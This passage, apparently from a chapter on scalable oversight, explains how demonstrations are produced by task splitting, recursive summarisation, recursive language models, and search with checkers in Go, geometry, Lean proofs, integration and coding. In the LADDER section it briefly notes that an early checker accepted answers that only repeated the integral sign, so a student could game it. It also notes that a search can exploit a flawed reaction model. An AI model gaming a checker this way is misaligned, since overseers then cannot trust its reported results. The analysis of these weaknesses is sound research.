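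The disagreement matters because a sound argument passes only if judges accept every step. If they wrongly reject 10% of valid steps, an argument with five valid steps passes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Several judges could vote on each step, but this doesn't help if they all lack the same piece of context. Ought expected better results from clearer guidelines, larger trees and evidence other than direct quotations.

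### A tree of summaries

OpenAI chose summarising books, a task that is easier to split. A person needs more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, but can read and summarise a passage of a few hundred words in about six and a half minutes. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used summaries of passages to help people summarise whole novels they hadn't read.

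Software cut each book into passages and arranged the work as a tree. The table shows a typical tree, with lengths in tokens. The number of summaries at level 2 follows from the other figures.

| Level | Summaries per book | What each one summarises | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 |
| 1 | About 20 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 |
| 2 | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 |
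| 3 | 1 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 |

The student, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. To give it some idea of the story so far, the software also showed it earlier summaries from the same level. Training moved up the tree:

1. People wrote summaries of passages from the opening of each book, and the student learned to imitate them by behaviour cloning.
2. People compared pairs of the student's own summaries. A second model learned to predict their choices and served as the grader in reinforcement learning.
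3. The student summarised the first 10 to 13 passages, and the software joined these summaries together. People then summarised the joined text, or compared the student's attempts to do so.
4. Once the results looked good enough, the researchers trained the same student on tasks from every level.

From the third step on, people wrote demonstrations with the student's help. At the top of the tree, they could summarise a whole novel in 10 to 15 minutes by working from what the student had written. Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons in total. In the same amount of time, people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

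Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification with two simplifications. A program split the task, as in 2018. They also did not distill the whole tree into one call, which would have needed a student model that could read a book at once, so a new summary still took more than 200 calls.

A comparison took people about 1.8 minutes when they judged three summaries of the same passage together, while a demonstration took 6.5 minutes. In a test on opening passages, a student trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. At these speeds, the mixed set takes about 1,380 hours of human work, compared with about 2,170 for the demonstrations alone. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal, so comparisons helped more than extra demonstrations only once the student was already fairly good.

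### Ratings by people who had read the books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. These were too new to appear in the student's training data. Two people read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated the student's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

More than 5% of the best student's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. The largest student did significantly better after reinforcement learning than after copying demonstrations alone. Given today's models, these scores are only of historical interest, but the mistakes still help us understand how splitting affects a task.

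One of the worst summaries was of *In an Instant*, whose narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the student's version, the crash kills a different character, Mo, who later turns up at a wedding. Readers gave this summary a 2, compared with 6.3 for the best summary by a person. They said the student often confused characters like this, and that its summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, *A Promised Land*, didn't mention that he became president.

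### What got lost between levels

A book of 200 passages has about 120,000 tokens, and its final summary has at most 384, or about one for every 300 in the book. Any summary that short leaves out nearly everything, but a tree makes this harder because each call must decide what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter.

In a mystery, for example, a detail in the second chapter may matter only because of the ending. A growing resentment between two characters may appear as many small signs, each too minor to include in its passage's summary, so the final summary misses a major theme. A passage can also be misread without its context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the student saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

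The training couldn't correct such errors because people judged each summary against the text the student had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. A level-1 summary that repeated the false proposal would have counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people and the student consult the original text, but the student's context was too small and people would have had more work to do.

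In a small experiment with questions about stories, summaries were more useful for answering a question when they were written with that question in mind. Only 10 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the student's ordinary summaries. When the researchers put the question into the prompt at every level, so that each call could include relevant facts, 29 of the final texts gave the correct answer. Both figures are rough, because the researchers judged the answers themselves and many of the questions seemed to belong to the wrong book. This method also requires running the whole tree again for every new question.

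The readers' ratings fit this explanation. Only 6 of the 40 books were nonfiction, but their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average score. A chapter of history may make more sense on its own than a chapter of a novel. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that six books are too few to be sure.

### Training on the lower levels

Training at the bottom of the tree carried over to the top. Models trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. More training on passages also improved summaries one level up, because those were built from better passage summaries.

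This is encouraging for a developer with few demonstrations of the complete task, but summaries are an unusually favourable case. In every task in the tree, the student shortens a text of moderate length, so the top level requires almost the same skill as the bottom. In a transit plan, by contrast, estimating the cost of a tunnel gives little practice in choosing between two routes.

Good summaries at each level also didn't guarantee a good summary of the whole book. People scored whole-book summaries much lower than they scored summaries at any single level against the text those were made from, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

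Further training at the top of the tree didn't solve this. The last large model that Wu and colleagues trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. They suspected that poor summaries from lower in the tree had made people's judgments less reliable, since people agreed less often when the text they worked from was incoherent. But they couldn't rule out chance or a programming error.

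### Models that choose how to split

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model decide how to split a long text, instead of using a fixed rule that cuts a book every 600 tokens regardless of the story or the question. The software stores the text as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up and send pieces to copies of itself. The model can also go back to the original text, which Wu's student could not do.

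Suppose someone asks a model which of 500 customer complaints concern late deliveries and came from repeat customers. The model might print a few complaints to see how they look, use code to find the ones from repeat customers, send those to copies of itself in groups of 20, and count the replies with code. Each copy sees only its instructions and 20 complaints, so its work doesn't fill up the first model's context.

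With GPT-5, this method handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window. It also scored a median of 26% higher across the tests than summarising older material to make room, at a similar cost.

In the original experiments, the copies couldn't call further copies by default. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and explored deeper recursion. The models made redundant calls, broke the required format and used far more tokens.

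### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), by two of the same researchers and a new colleague, studies how to teach this. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions mostly 4 to 64 times longer. The table gives average scores out of 100, before and after training, for three ways of using the model on four of the tasks.

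| Task | Reads all the text directly | Writes code, without copies | Writes code and calls copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks: follow links through a network | 8 → 8 | 14 → 84 | 30 → 98 |
| OOLONG: sort many short texts by meaning and count them | 32 → 32 | 14 → 0 | 32 → 60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: find all pairs of texts that meet a condition | 24 → 28 | 10 → 34 | 18 → 75 |
| Ada-LEval: pick the best answer from a long list | 28 → 36 | 16 → 32 | 24 → 46 |

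Code alone was nearly enough for GraphWalks, because a program that follows links in a small network also works in a large one. Code alone failed on OOLONG, which requires reading and understanding each text. With copies of itself to do the reading, the model could repeat the procedure it had learned on short inputs as often as needed.

Each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and the researchers reported the best version from each training run, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, the gap between reading directly and calling copies is large on three of the four tasks.

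This kind of transfer differs from the easy-to-hard generalisation that Kordi and colleagues found so limited. A longer OOLONG task contains more texts, but they are no harder to classify. Splitting turns one unfamiliar task into many familiar ones, which Zhang and colleagues describe as keeping each call "locally in-distribution". Splitting doesn't help with a task that has a single hard step, such as finding the key idea of a proof.

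### Demonstrations of splitting that a model wrote

On eight more realistic benchmarks, training on the short tasks helped much less. It raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1% to 48.5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore produced demonstrations of better splitting, without asking people to write any:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples of each benchmark, along with some of Qwen's attempts, and proposed a way to split the task.
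2. It then built artificial tasks that the same method would solve, such as questions about invented companies or fictional court cases, with answers known in advance.
3. A recursive model attempted these tasks with the proposed method as a hint.
4. Software kept attempts according to their score on the artificial task and the opinion of another model, GPT-5-mini.
5. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on the attempts they had kept.

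The training set had 8,015 records of a model directing the work and 1,465 of a copy answering one piece. In the artificial tasks for three of the benchmarks, software replaced the copies by looking up prepared answers, with occasional mistakes added to imitate a real copy. This took less computation than running real copies. Prepared answers are enough because the student only has to learn what to ask and how to use the reply.

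The resulting student, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5%, a rise of 12.4 points. It called copies in 97% of its attempts, up from 43%, and needed about a third as many turns.

The gains were uneven, however. The student gained an average of 2.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus, LongReason and OBLIQ-Bench, whose questions shared almost no wording with the artificial ones. It gained an average of 18.5 points on the other five benchmarks, some of which used nearly the same instructions as the artificial questions, although the documents differed. Other differences may also have contributed to the gap, such as LongReason's high starting score of 85%. But the student seems to have learned procedures for specific kinds of task, rather than how to split any task.

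Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the hardest part of these demonstrations, which was how to split each task. The researchers didn't report Opus 5.5's own performance on the eight benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the student outperformed it. The researchers also knew the answers to the artificial tasks only because the software had invented the facts, rearranged real documents in a way it had recorded, or reused questions that already had answers. None of these methods works for an unanswered question about the real world.

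### Learning to hand over the rest of a task

Zhang and colleagues also tested deeper recursion. They took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into random chains of four. The model had to solve each task before it could see the next, with two attempts at each. If it did as well on chained tasks as on separate ones, it would finish about 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the chains.

The model finished only 55.2% of chains when it worked through each one in a single long context. When the researchers told it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy, which would do the same, the rate fell to 47.2%. Further fine-tuning on artificial examples of these handoffs raised it to 77.5%. The same fine-tuning made the original Qwen3.8-27B worse, because that model couldn't yet solve the individual tasks reliably.

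A fresh copy helped even though the tasks were unrelated, so much of the original difficulty must have come from the growing context. The chains were also ideal for splitting because the tasks were unrelated. A copy can start on the third task without needing anything from the first two, whereas someone who starts a mystery at the third chapter has missed part of the story.

### When a model can read the whole book

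The Qwen3 model in the table above has a standard context window of 262,144 tokens, 128 times as long as GPT-3's in 2021. An average book from Wu's training set has a little over 100,000 words and would fill about half of that window. A model that reads the whole chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* has the information it needs to recognise an invitation to dance.

Splitting documents that fit easily in a model's context window can hurt performance. In ExpertLongBench, models write detailed reports on case files of about 31,000 tokens. The original Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.2% when it read the files directly and 53.1% when it had to split them. RLM-27B later reached 71.2% by splitting, but the researchers didn't give comparable training to a model that read the files directly.

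But splitting did better on longer inputs. With documents of about 675,000 tokens, the original model scored 44.1% by reading directly and 51.4% by splitting. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose collection of 456 million tokens is equivalent to about 3,400 novels, direct reading scored zero and splitting scored 64.8%. Longer context windows have therefore removed the need to split a novel, but people now give models much larger collections.

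They also don't help the person who trains the model. Wu and colleagues split books partly because GPT-3 couldn't read them and partly because people didn't have 12 hours to check each summary. Even if a model reads a novel in one call, its overseer still needs 12 hours to check the summary properly. With a tree of summaries, a person who doubts one fact can trace it down to the passage it came from.

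Recursive language models leave a similar record, but it can be very long. On the eight benchmarks, RLM-27B made an average of 98.5 calls to copies of itself per task and sent them about 276,000 tokens. That is roughly 207,000 words, which one of Wu's readers would need about 25 hours to read. An overseer would have to check a sample of the calls instead, and might approve every call in it without noticing that the model had sent its copies the wrong questions.

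## Search that writes the demonstrations: board games and formal proof

In board games and formal mathematics, a program can judge the result exactly. The rules of Go, for example, determine who won however strange the moves looked, so no overseer has to check the moves. Computers have produced millions of demonstrations in these domains that people could not have supplied.

### Expert iteration in Hex

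Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, proposed expert iteration, a way to train a game-playing program when there is no strong player to copy. They tested it on Hex, in which two players take turns to place stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to join their own pair of opposite edges. The student is a neural network that picks a move at a glance. The "expert" is a slower program that searches through possible continuations with the student's help. Each round has four steps:

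1. The student plays against itself, and the software saves positions from these games.
2. The expert searches from each saved position and usually finds a better move than the student's first choice.
3. The student trains to predict the expert's moves.
4. The search starts using the new student, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

In the terms of iterated amplification, the search amplifies the student and the training distils the result.

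The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from the current position, runs more of them on moves that have done well so far, and then plays the move it has tried most. It needs no knowledge of strategy, because even if it finishes each simulated game with random moves, somebody wins, and good moves lead to more wins than bad ones.

Anthony and colleagues first tested the copying step alone. A student trained on 400,000 of the search's decisions won 87 of 162 games against the search, so copying caused no measurable loss in playing strength. In earlier Atari work, which they cite, the student still played much worse than its search even after training on 800,000 moves.

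They also found that the student played better if it copied how often the search had tried each move, instead of only the final choice. The improvement was about 50 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games against a student that had copied only final choices. If the search divides its simulations almost equally between two moves, the student learns that both are good, whereas a human game record contains only the move the player made.

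If the expert never improves, the method reduces to DAgger with a program in place of the person, and the student gets no better than its expert. The progress came from putting the student network back into the search. The search with the network won 97% of games against the search alone. Running the network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the simulations without the network gave a win rate of only 56%. After repeated rounds, a program that started with only the rules defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion among Hex programs.

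### AlphaGo with human games

DeepMind's first AlphaGo started by copying people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the developers took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. People had played those games for pleasure, but paying them Mercor's average rate, at ten seconds a move, would have cost about $9 million.

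The student learned to predict the human move 57% of the time. The developers then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against itself, and the new version won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only learned to copy human moves. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

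AlphaGo's search worked better with the student that had only copied people than with the stronger one trained further by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a wide range of promising moves, whereas the further training had made the student concentrate on a single best move. Human demonstrations were therefore still useful for deciding which moves to examine.

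### One round of AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Its developers gave it the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change the game. Its network started with random weights. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

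A round of training has four parts, which run at the same time on different machines:

1. **Play.** The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds.
2. **Record.** For every position, the software stores the share of simulations that went to each move, along with the eventual winner.
3. **Train.** The network trains on positions from the most recent 500,000 games.
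4. **Test.** After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. A network of equal strength would do this only about 2% of the time.

At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(simulations so far from this position) / (1 + N)

Q is the average prediction for the positions reached after that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is how often the search has already tried it, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves the network gave a high probability, but it shrinks each time the search tries them. The search therefore moves away from a high-probability move that keeps leading to bad positions.

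Suppose the network gives move A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, but most simulations of A run into a reply that loses a group of stones. The search might end up trying A 400 times, B 1,100 times and C 100 times. The network then trains towards 25%, 69% and 6% for this position. It also learns to predict the winner of the game. Training reduces the following error, along with a small penalty on large weights:

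error = (z − v)² − sum of π log p

Here z is 1 if the player to move won and −1 if they lost, v is the network's prediction of z, π is the share of simulations that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so one round produces nearly 4 million demonstrations. The first full training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, or roughly 700 million demonstrations, about 25 times as many as in the human collection. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

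Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. The table shows Elo ratings from a tournament with five seconds a move. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | Trained on them first | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Trained on them first | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0, 2017) | Trained on them first | 4,858 |
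| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

The 100–0 score doesn't measure the effect of dropping human games, because the two programs differed in other ways. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design together added about 1,200 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it had the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed features, so this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games either.

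Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to copy human moves. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use and later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners study these long capturing sequences early.

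The last row of the table shows how strong the distilled student was when it had to choose a move in one call. It was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which needed search and 176 graphics processors. But the same network was 2,130 points stronger with five seconds of search per move, so even after training on 29 million games, it couldn't do in one call everything that the search could do.

### Random theorems for AlphaGeometry

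People have written many geometry proofs, but few in a form that a computer can check, because ordinary proofs are hard to translate into that form. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which learned from theorems that a program had generated.

The program draws a random diagram by adding points and lines one at a time. A deduction engine then applies rules of geometry and algebra until it can derive nothing new. For each derived fact, the program traces back through the steps to find the smallest part of the diagram that the proof needs. This gives a theorem, its premises and a proof.

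These proofs contain only steps that the engine can already find. Olympiad problems often require something extra, such as a point that isn't in the question. Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, and a point D halfway between B and C. The engine deduces that the angles at B and C are equal, using D in the proof. The statement about the angles can be made without D, so the software removes D from the premises and makes "add the midpoint of BC" the first step of the proof. The student gets an example of adding a helpful point, although the software only had to check which points in the diagram were missing from the question.

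The researchers ran this process on 100,000 processors for three days. After they removed duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million involved an added point. They trained a small language model with 151 million weights on the whole set, then fine-tuned it on the 9 million. To solve a new problem, the engine first deduces all it can. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model proposes a new point and the engine tries again.

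The test was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of which appeared in the training set.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method (algebra, the previous best) | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with rules of thumb designed by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, close to the score of an average gold medallist. The engine could solve 14 without the student, so the synthetic demonstrations account for the other 11. The student learned more from them about where to add points than people had managed to write down as rules. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 when it trained on a fifth of the data.

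The training examples were mostly much easier than the test problems. Only about 0.05% of the synthetic proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the olympiad problems. The student could handle the harder problems partly because it only had to supply one point at a time, while the engine deduced the other steps of the proof.

AlphaGeometry used a program to generate all its demonstrations before training began, so their quality depended on the deduction rules and drawing steps that people had given the program. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it didn't use its student to make better demonstrations for the next round.

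### AlphaProof and formal proof

AlphaProof brought the repeated loop to other kinds of mathematics. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built AlphaProof around Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof consists of commands, called tactics, that each change what remains to be proved. A small trusted program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

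A Go program can start from random moves because any sequence of legal moves eventually produces a winner. Random text almost never forms a valid tactic, so AlphaProof had to start from human-written material. Its network of 3 billion weights first learned from a large collection of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

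AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, and few existed in Lean, so the researchers trained a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language. This produced around 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practise proving or disproving them. For example, if a translation leaves out the condition that x is positive, the statement may become false, and AlphaProof can try to disprove it.

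In each attempt, the software sets AlphaProof either to prove or to disprove a statement. A tree search, guided by the network, tries sequences of tactics until Lean accepts a proof or time runs out. The network then trains on the successful attempts, learning which tactics to try and how many more steps a proof is likely to need. This phase took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

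For the hardest problems, the researchers added a second phase of training specific to each one. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on those before it returns to the original. The proofs it finds, which Lean checks, work like demonstrations for that one problem.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. This score is only loosely comparable to contestants' scores, because each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of computing and experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

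The next table gives the percentage of problems solved on three collections. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was the strongest earlier prover that Hubert and colleagues list.

| System and average computing per problem | miniF2F (school contests) | Past IMO problems, no geometry | Putnam (undergraduate contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9 | not reported | 5.3 |
| AlphaProof, 2 minutes on one chip | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
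| AlphaProof, 12 hours on one chip | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| AlphaProof with problem variants, 50 chip-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| AlphaProof with problem variants, 500 chip-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The miniF2F scores aren't strictly comparable, because AlphaProof was tested on a corrected version of the benchmark. The gap on the Putnam problems is far too large for such differences to explain. Hubert and colleagues published in November 2025, so their results are a lower bound on what formal provers could do in late 2026.

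### Exact rules, a checker and cheap attempts

Search can look ahead in Go because software can compute exactly which position follows each move. In Lean, it can compute exactly what remains to be proved after each tactic. Someone planning a transit system has no exact rules for computing how passengers or voters will react. A developer could train a model to predict their reactions, but a search would then find plans that look good only because the model is wrong, as well as plans that work.

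Exact rules also let a program invent practice problems. According to Trinh and colleagues, applying their method to another field requires a formal description of its objects, a way to generate random premises, an engine that deduces facts from them, and a way to trace each fact back to its premises. They expected difficulties even in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where formal descriptions were still immature. A program can't use this method to generate true statements about the best treatment for a disease.

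A checker lets the student learn from attempts that no person has read, but it covers only what somebody has written down formally. One 2004 IMO problem concerns a point between B and C, but AlphaGeometry's solution shows only that the point is on the line through B and C, because the translated problem required no more. An inaccurate translation does little harm in practice problems, but it matters to somebody who wants an answer to their own question. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting, and Hubert and colleagues consider how to teach an AI mathematical taste an open question.

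Even a perfect checker doesn't help if the student rarely succeeds. Lean checks proofs in number theory and combinatorics equally well, but with its largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the past IMO problems in number theory and only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

The system must also be able to make many attempts quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A drug company eventually finds out whether a treatment works, but it can't run millions of clinical trials. Writing software falls in between, because tests can run in seconds but may miss a security hole.

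### A goal from outside

Expert iteration and iterated amplification have similar training loops. Christiano and colleagues compare both to dynamic programming, in which a program solves small cases, stores the answers in a table and uses them to solve larger cases. In both methods, a neural network replaces the table.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) contrasts expert iteration, which has an outside goal such as winning under the rules of Go, with iterated amplification, where the goal is only implicit in how the overseer combines the subanswers. The paper presents its experiment as evidence that a similar loop can work without an outside goal.

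Training towards an outside goal, such as winning a game, can correct the student's mistakes. If AlphaGo Zero's network overestimates its chances in a kind of position, the program will steer towards such positions and lose, and training on those losses will lower its predictions. But if an amplified team consistently makes the same mistake, such as leaving maintenance out of every estimate for a bridge, training won't correct it unless the overseer asks a question that exposes it.

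## Breaking mathematics and coding problems into easier ones

A checker can also expose mistakes in how a model splits a problem. If the split is bad, the combined answer usually fails the check, and software can discard it without anyone reading the split. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 rely on this, using a language model to split or simplify problems that are too hard for the student. Most use a program or a known answer to choose which results to keep. In iterated amplification, a person would do the splitting.

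### A ladder of easier integrals

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) trained a student, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, to find indefinite integrals, which means finding a function with a given derivative. They collected 110 university-level problems that GPT-4o could solve and the student could not. About half came from textbooks, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. They used 10 problems for training and 100 for testing.

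Reinforcement learning on the 10 problems alone failed, as it usually does when a student almost never succeeds. The score never rose above 3% and fell to 0% within 30 steps. LADDER therefore makes easier problems to practise on:

1. The model lists changes that affect how hard an integral is, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator.
2. Software picks three to five of these changes at random and asks the model for ten new integrals that use them.
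3. The model simplifies the new integrals in the same way, up to three levels below the original.
4. The student practises on all the new integrals by reinforcement learning, and a program checks its answers.

This produced about 500 integrals for each training problem. The model tended to repeat itself, so some prompts told it to think like Euler or Gauss.

The checker can test an answer without a known solution. Suppose the problem is to integrate 1/(1 + x²) and the student answers arctan x. The checker picks five random points between −10 and 10 and takes a short interval around each. On every interval, the change in the student's answer must match the area under 1/(1 + x²) to within 1%. Between 1.95 and 2.05, for example, the area is about 0.020, and arctan x also rises by 0.020. The wrong answer log(1 + x²) rises by 0.080, so it fails. Early versions of the checker accepted some answers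 that merely repeated the integral sign, so the researchers added a filter.

After training, the student solved 82% of the test problems, up from 1%. Before training, allowing ten attempts at each problem raised its score only to 2%, so training did more than repeated attempts could. However, the 1% understates the student's original ability at integration, because the researchers had chosen problems that it failed. Five of the roughly 5,000 practice integrals matched test problems, too few to explain the gain.

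About 8% of the "easier" integrals were too hard for a symbolic mathematics program to solve in five seconds, and many others were harder than the problems they came from. One example in the paper starts with (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), which simplifies to 1/(x² + 1). The model's first attempt at an easier version, x²/(x⁴ + 1), takes much more work to integrate, and its second, 1/(x² + 1), is the original problem in another form. Such mistakes waste computation but do little other harm, since problems the student always fails have no effect on its training.

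### Practising during the test

Simonds and Yoshiyama's other model was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They tested it on the 20-question qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee contest. It scored 50% before training on 9,000 variants of questions from earlier years, and 73% afterwards. OpenAI's o1 scored 80%.

The model was then also trained during the exam. For each question it had got wrong, it wrote about 800 variants and trained on them for 100 steps. The software restored the old weights before the next question. This raised the score to 90%, which meant three or four more correct answers.

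The 90% isn't comparable with o1's 80%, as Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge, because o1 had no checker. Their student also got credit if any of its attempts during the 100 steps was right. A fairer comparison is with the 73% student given 100 attempts at each question without further training, which helped less than practising did. Practice during the exam depended on the earlier training, since a student that skipped that training solved none of the additional questions.

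### Splitting by fixed rules

Some subjects have exact rules for splitting problems, so a model doesn't have to do it. In *VERIFY-RL*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the rules of calculus to split derivatives. To differentiate sin(cos(x²)), for example, the chain rule requires the derivative of cos(x²), which requires the derivative of x². Each part is easier than the whole problem, and its answer appears in the full answer. The rules produced a curriculum of 847 problems from 50 hard ones.

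They report that a student with 1.5 billion weights improved from 32% to 68% on the hardest level. This evidence is weak because the test had 20 problems per level, so a single pass could only give multiples of 5%. They also estimate that splits like LADDER's would lower the student's score by 4.8 points because 21.6% of them break at least one of the rules. But they calculated this loss by multiplying 21.6% by their own total gain, rather than training a student to measure it.

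### Joining proofs of subgoals

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which appeared in 2025, splits theorems in the proof language Lean. A large general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, writes an outline of the proof as a series of subgoals. To prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, for example, it might set three:

- n³ − n is divisible by 2.
- n³ − n is divisible by 3.
- A number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

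Lean accepts a placeholder where a proof is missing, so it can confirm that the subgoals would establish the theorem before anyone has proved them. A smaller prover with 7 billion weights then tries to prove each subgoal. If it proves them all, software inserts the proofs into the outline and Lean checks the complete proof. This proof and the large model's informal reasoning together form a demonstration. The developers fine-tune a student on these demonstrations and then train it by reinforcement learning, using Lean to check its proofs.

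The division of labour makes sense because a general model may find a good approach to a problem but get the details of Lean wrong, while a small prover is good at short formal steps. But Lean can't check whether a split is useful. A subgoal that restates the theorem in other words passes the first check and leaves the small prover with the same problem.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's scores in Hubert and colleagues' comparison don't show how much splitting contributed, because the system also had ordinary reinforcement learning.

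### Programs recombined from parts

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) splits programming problems into functions, named pieces of a program that each do one job. One copy of the model writes a plan describing up to six functions. Another copy writes eight versions of each function, given the plan but not the other functions. Software then combines the versions in different ways and runs the resulting programs on hidden tests.

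Suppose a plan calls for three functions, and the model gets each one right one time in eight. If it writes whole programs with the same skill, one in 512 will work, so eight programs have a 1.6% chance of including one that works. If it instead writes eight separate versions of each function, the chance of at least one right version of a given function is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%, and the chance of having one for all three is 0.66³, or about 28%. The model writes the same amount of code either way, but software can combine the separate versions into 8³ = 512 programs.

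Ordinary models aren't good at writing functions this way, so the researchers trained them on 15,000 competition problems. The training first improved the copy that writes plans and then the copy that writes functions. It scored a group of programs by

score = β × log(average of e^(r/β))

where r is 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. With β at 0.03, the value in one of their experiments, a single success among 512 programs gives a score of 0.81, although the average reward is only 0.002. A rare success therefore counts for a lot. Each plan or function gets credit for how much the score falls when the software leaves out the programs that used it.

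The table shows the percentage of 279 recent competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at each limit on tokens per problem. The fourth column is for a method that rewards a group of eight attempts if any of them succeeds.

| Tokens per problem | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reward for any success in eight | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 29 | 27 | 18 |
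| 10,000 | 21 | 32 | 31 | 25 |
| 50,000 | 30 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 40 | 41 | 44 |
| 500,000 | 39 | 44 | 46 | 48 |

DecompRL did worse with small token budgets and slightly better with large ones. At 500,000 tokens, it led by two points, or about six problems. Producing 512 programs took about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000, but total computing time fell by only 15% because most of it was spent testing the programs. Running the tests in parallel makes the saving larger.

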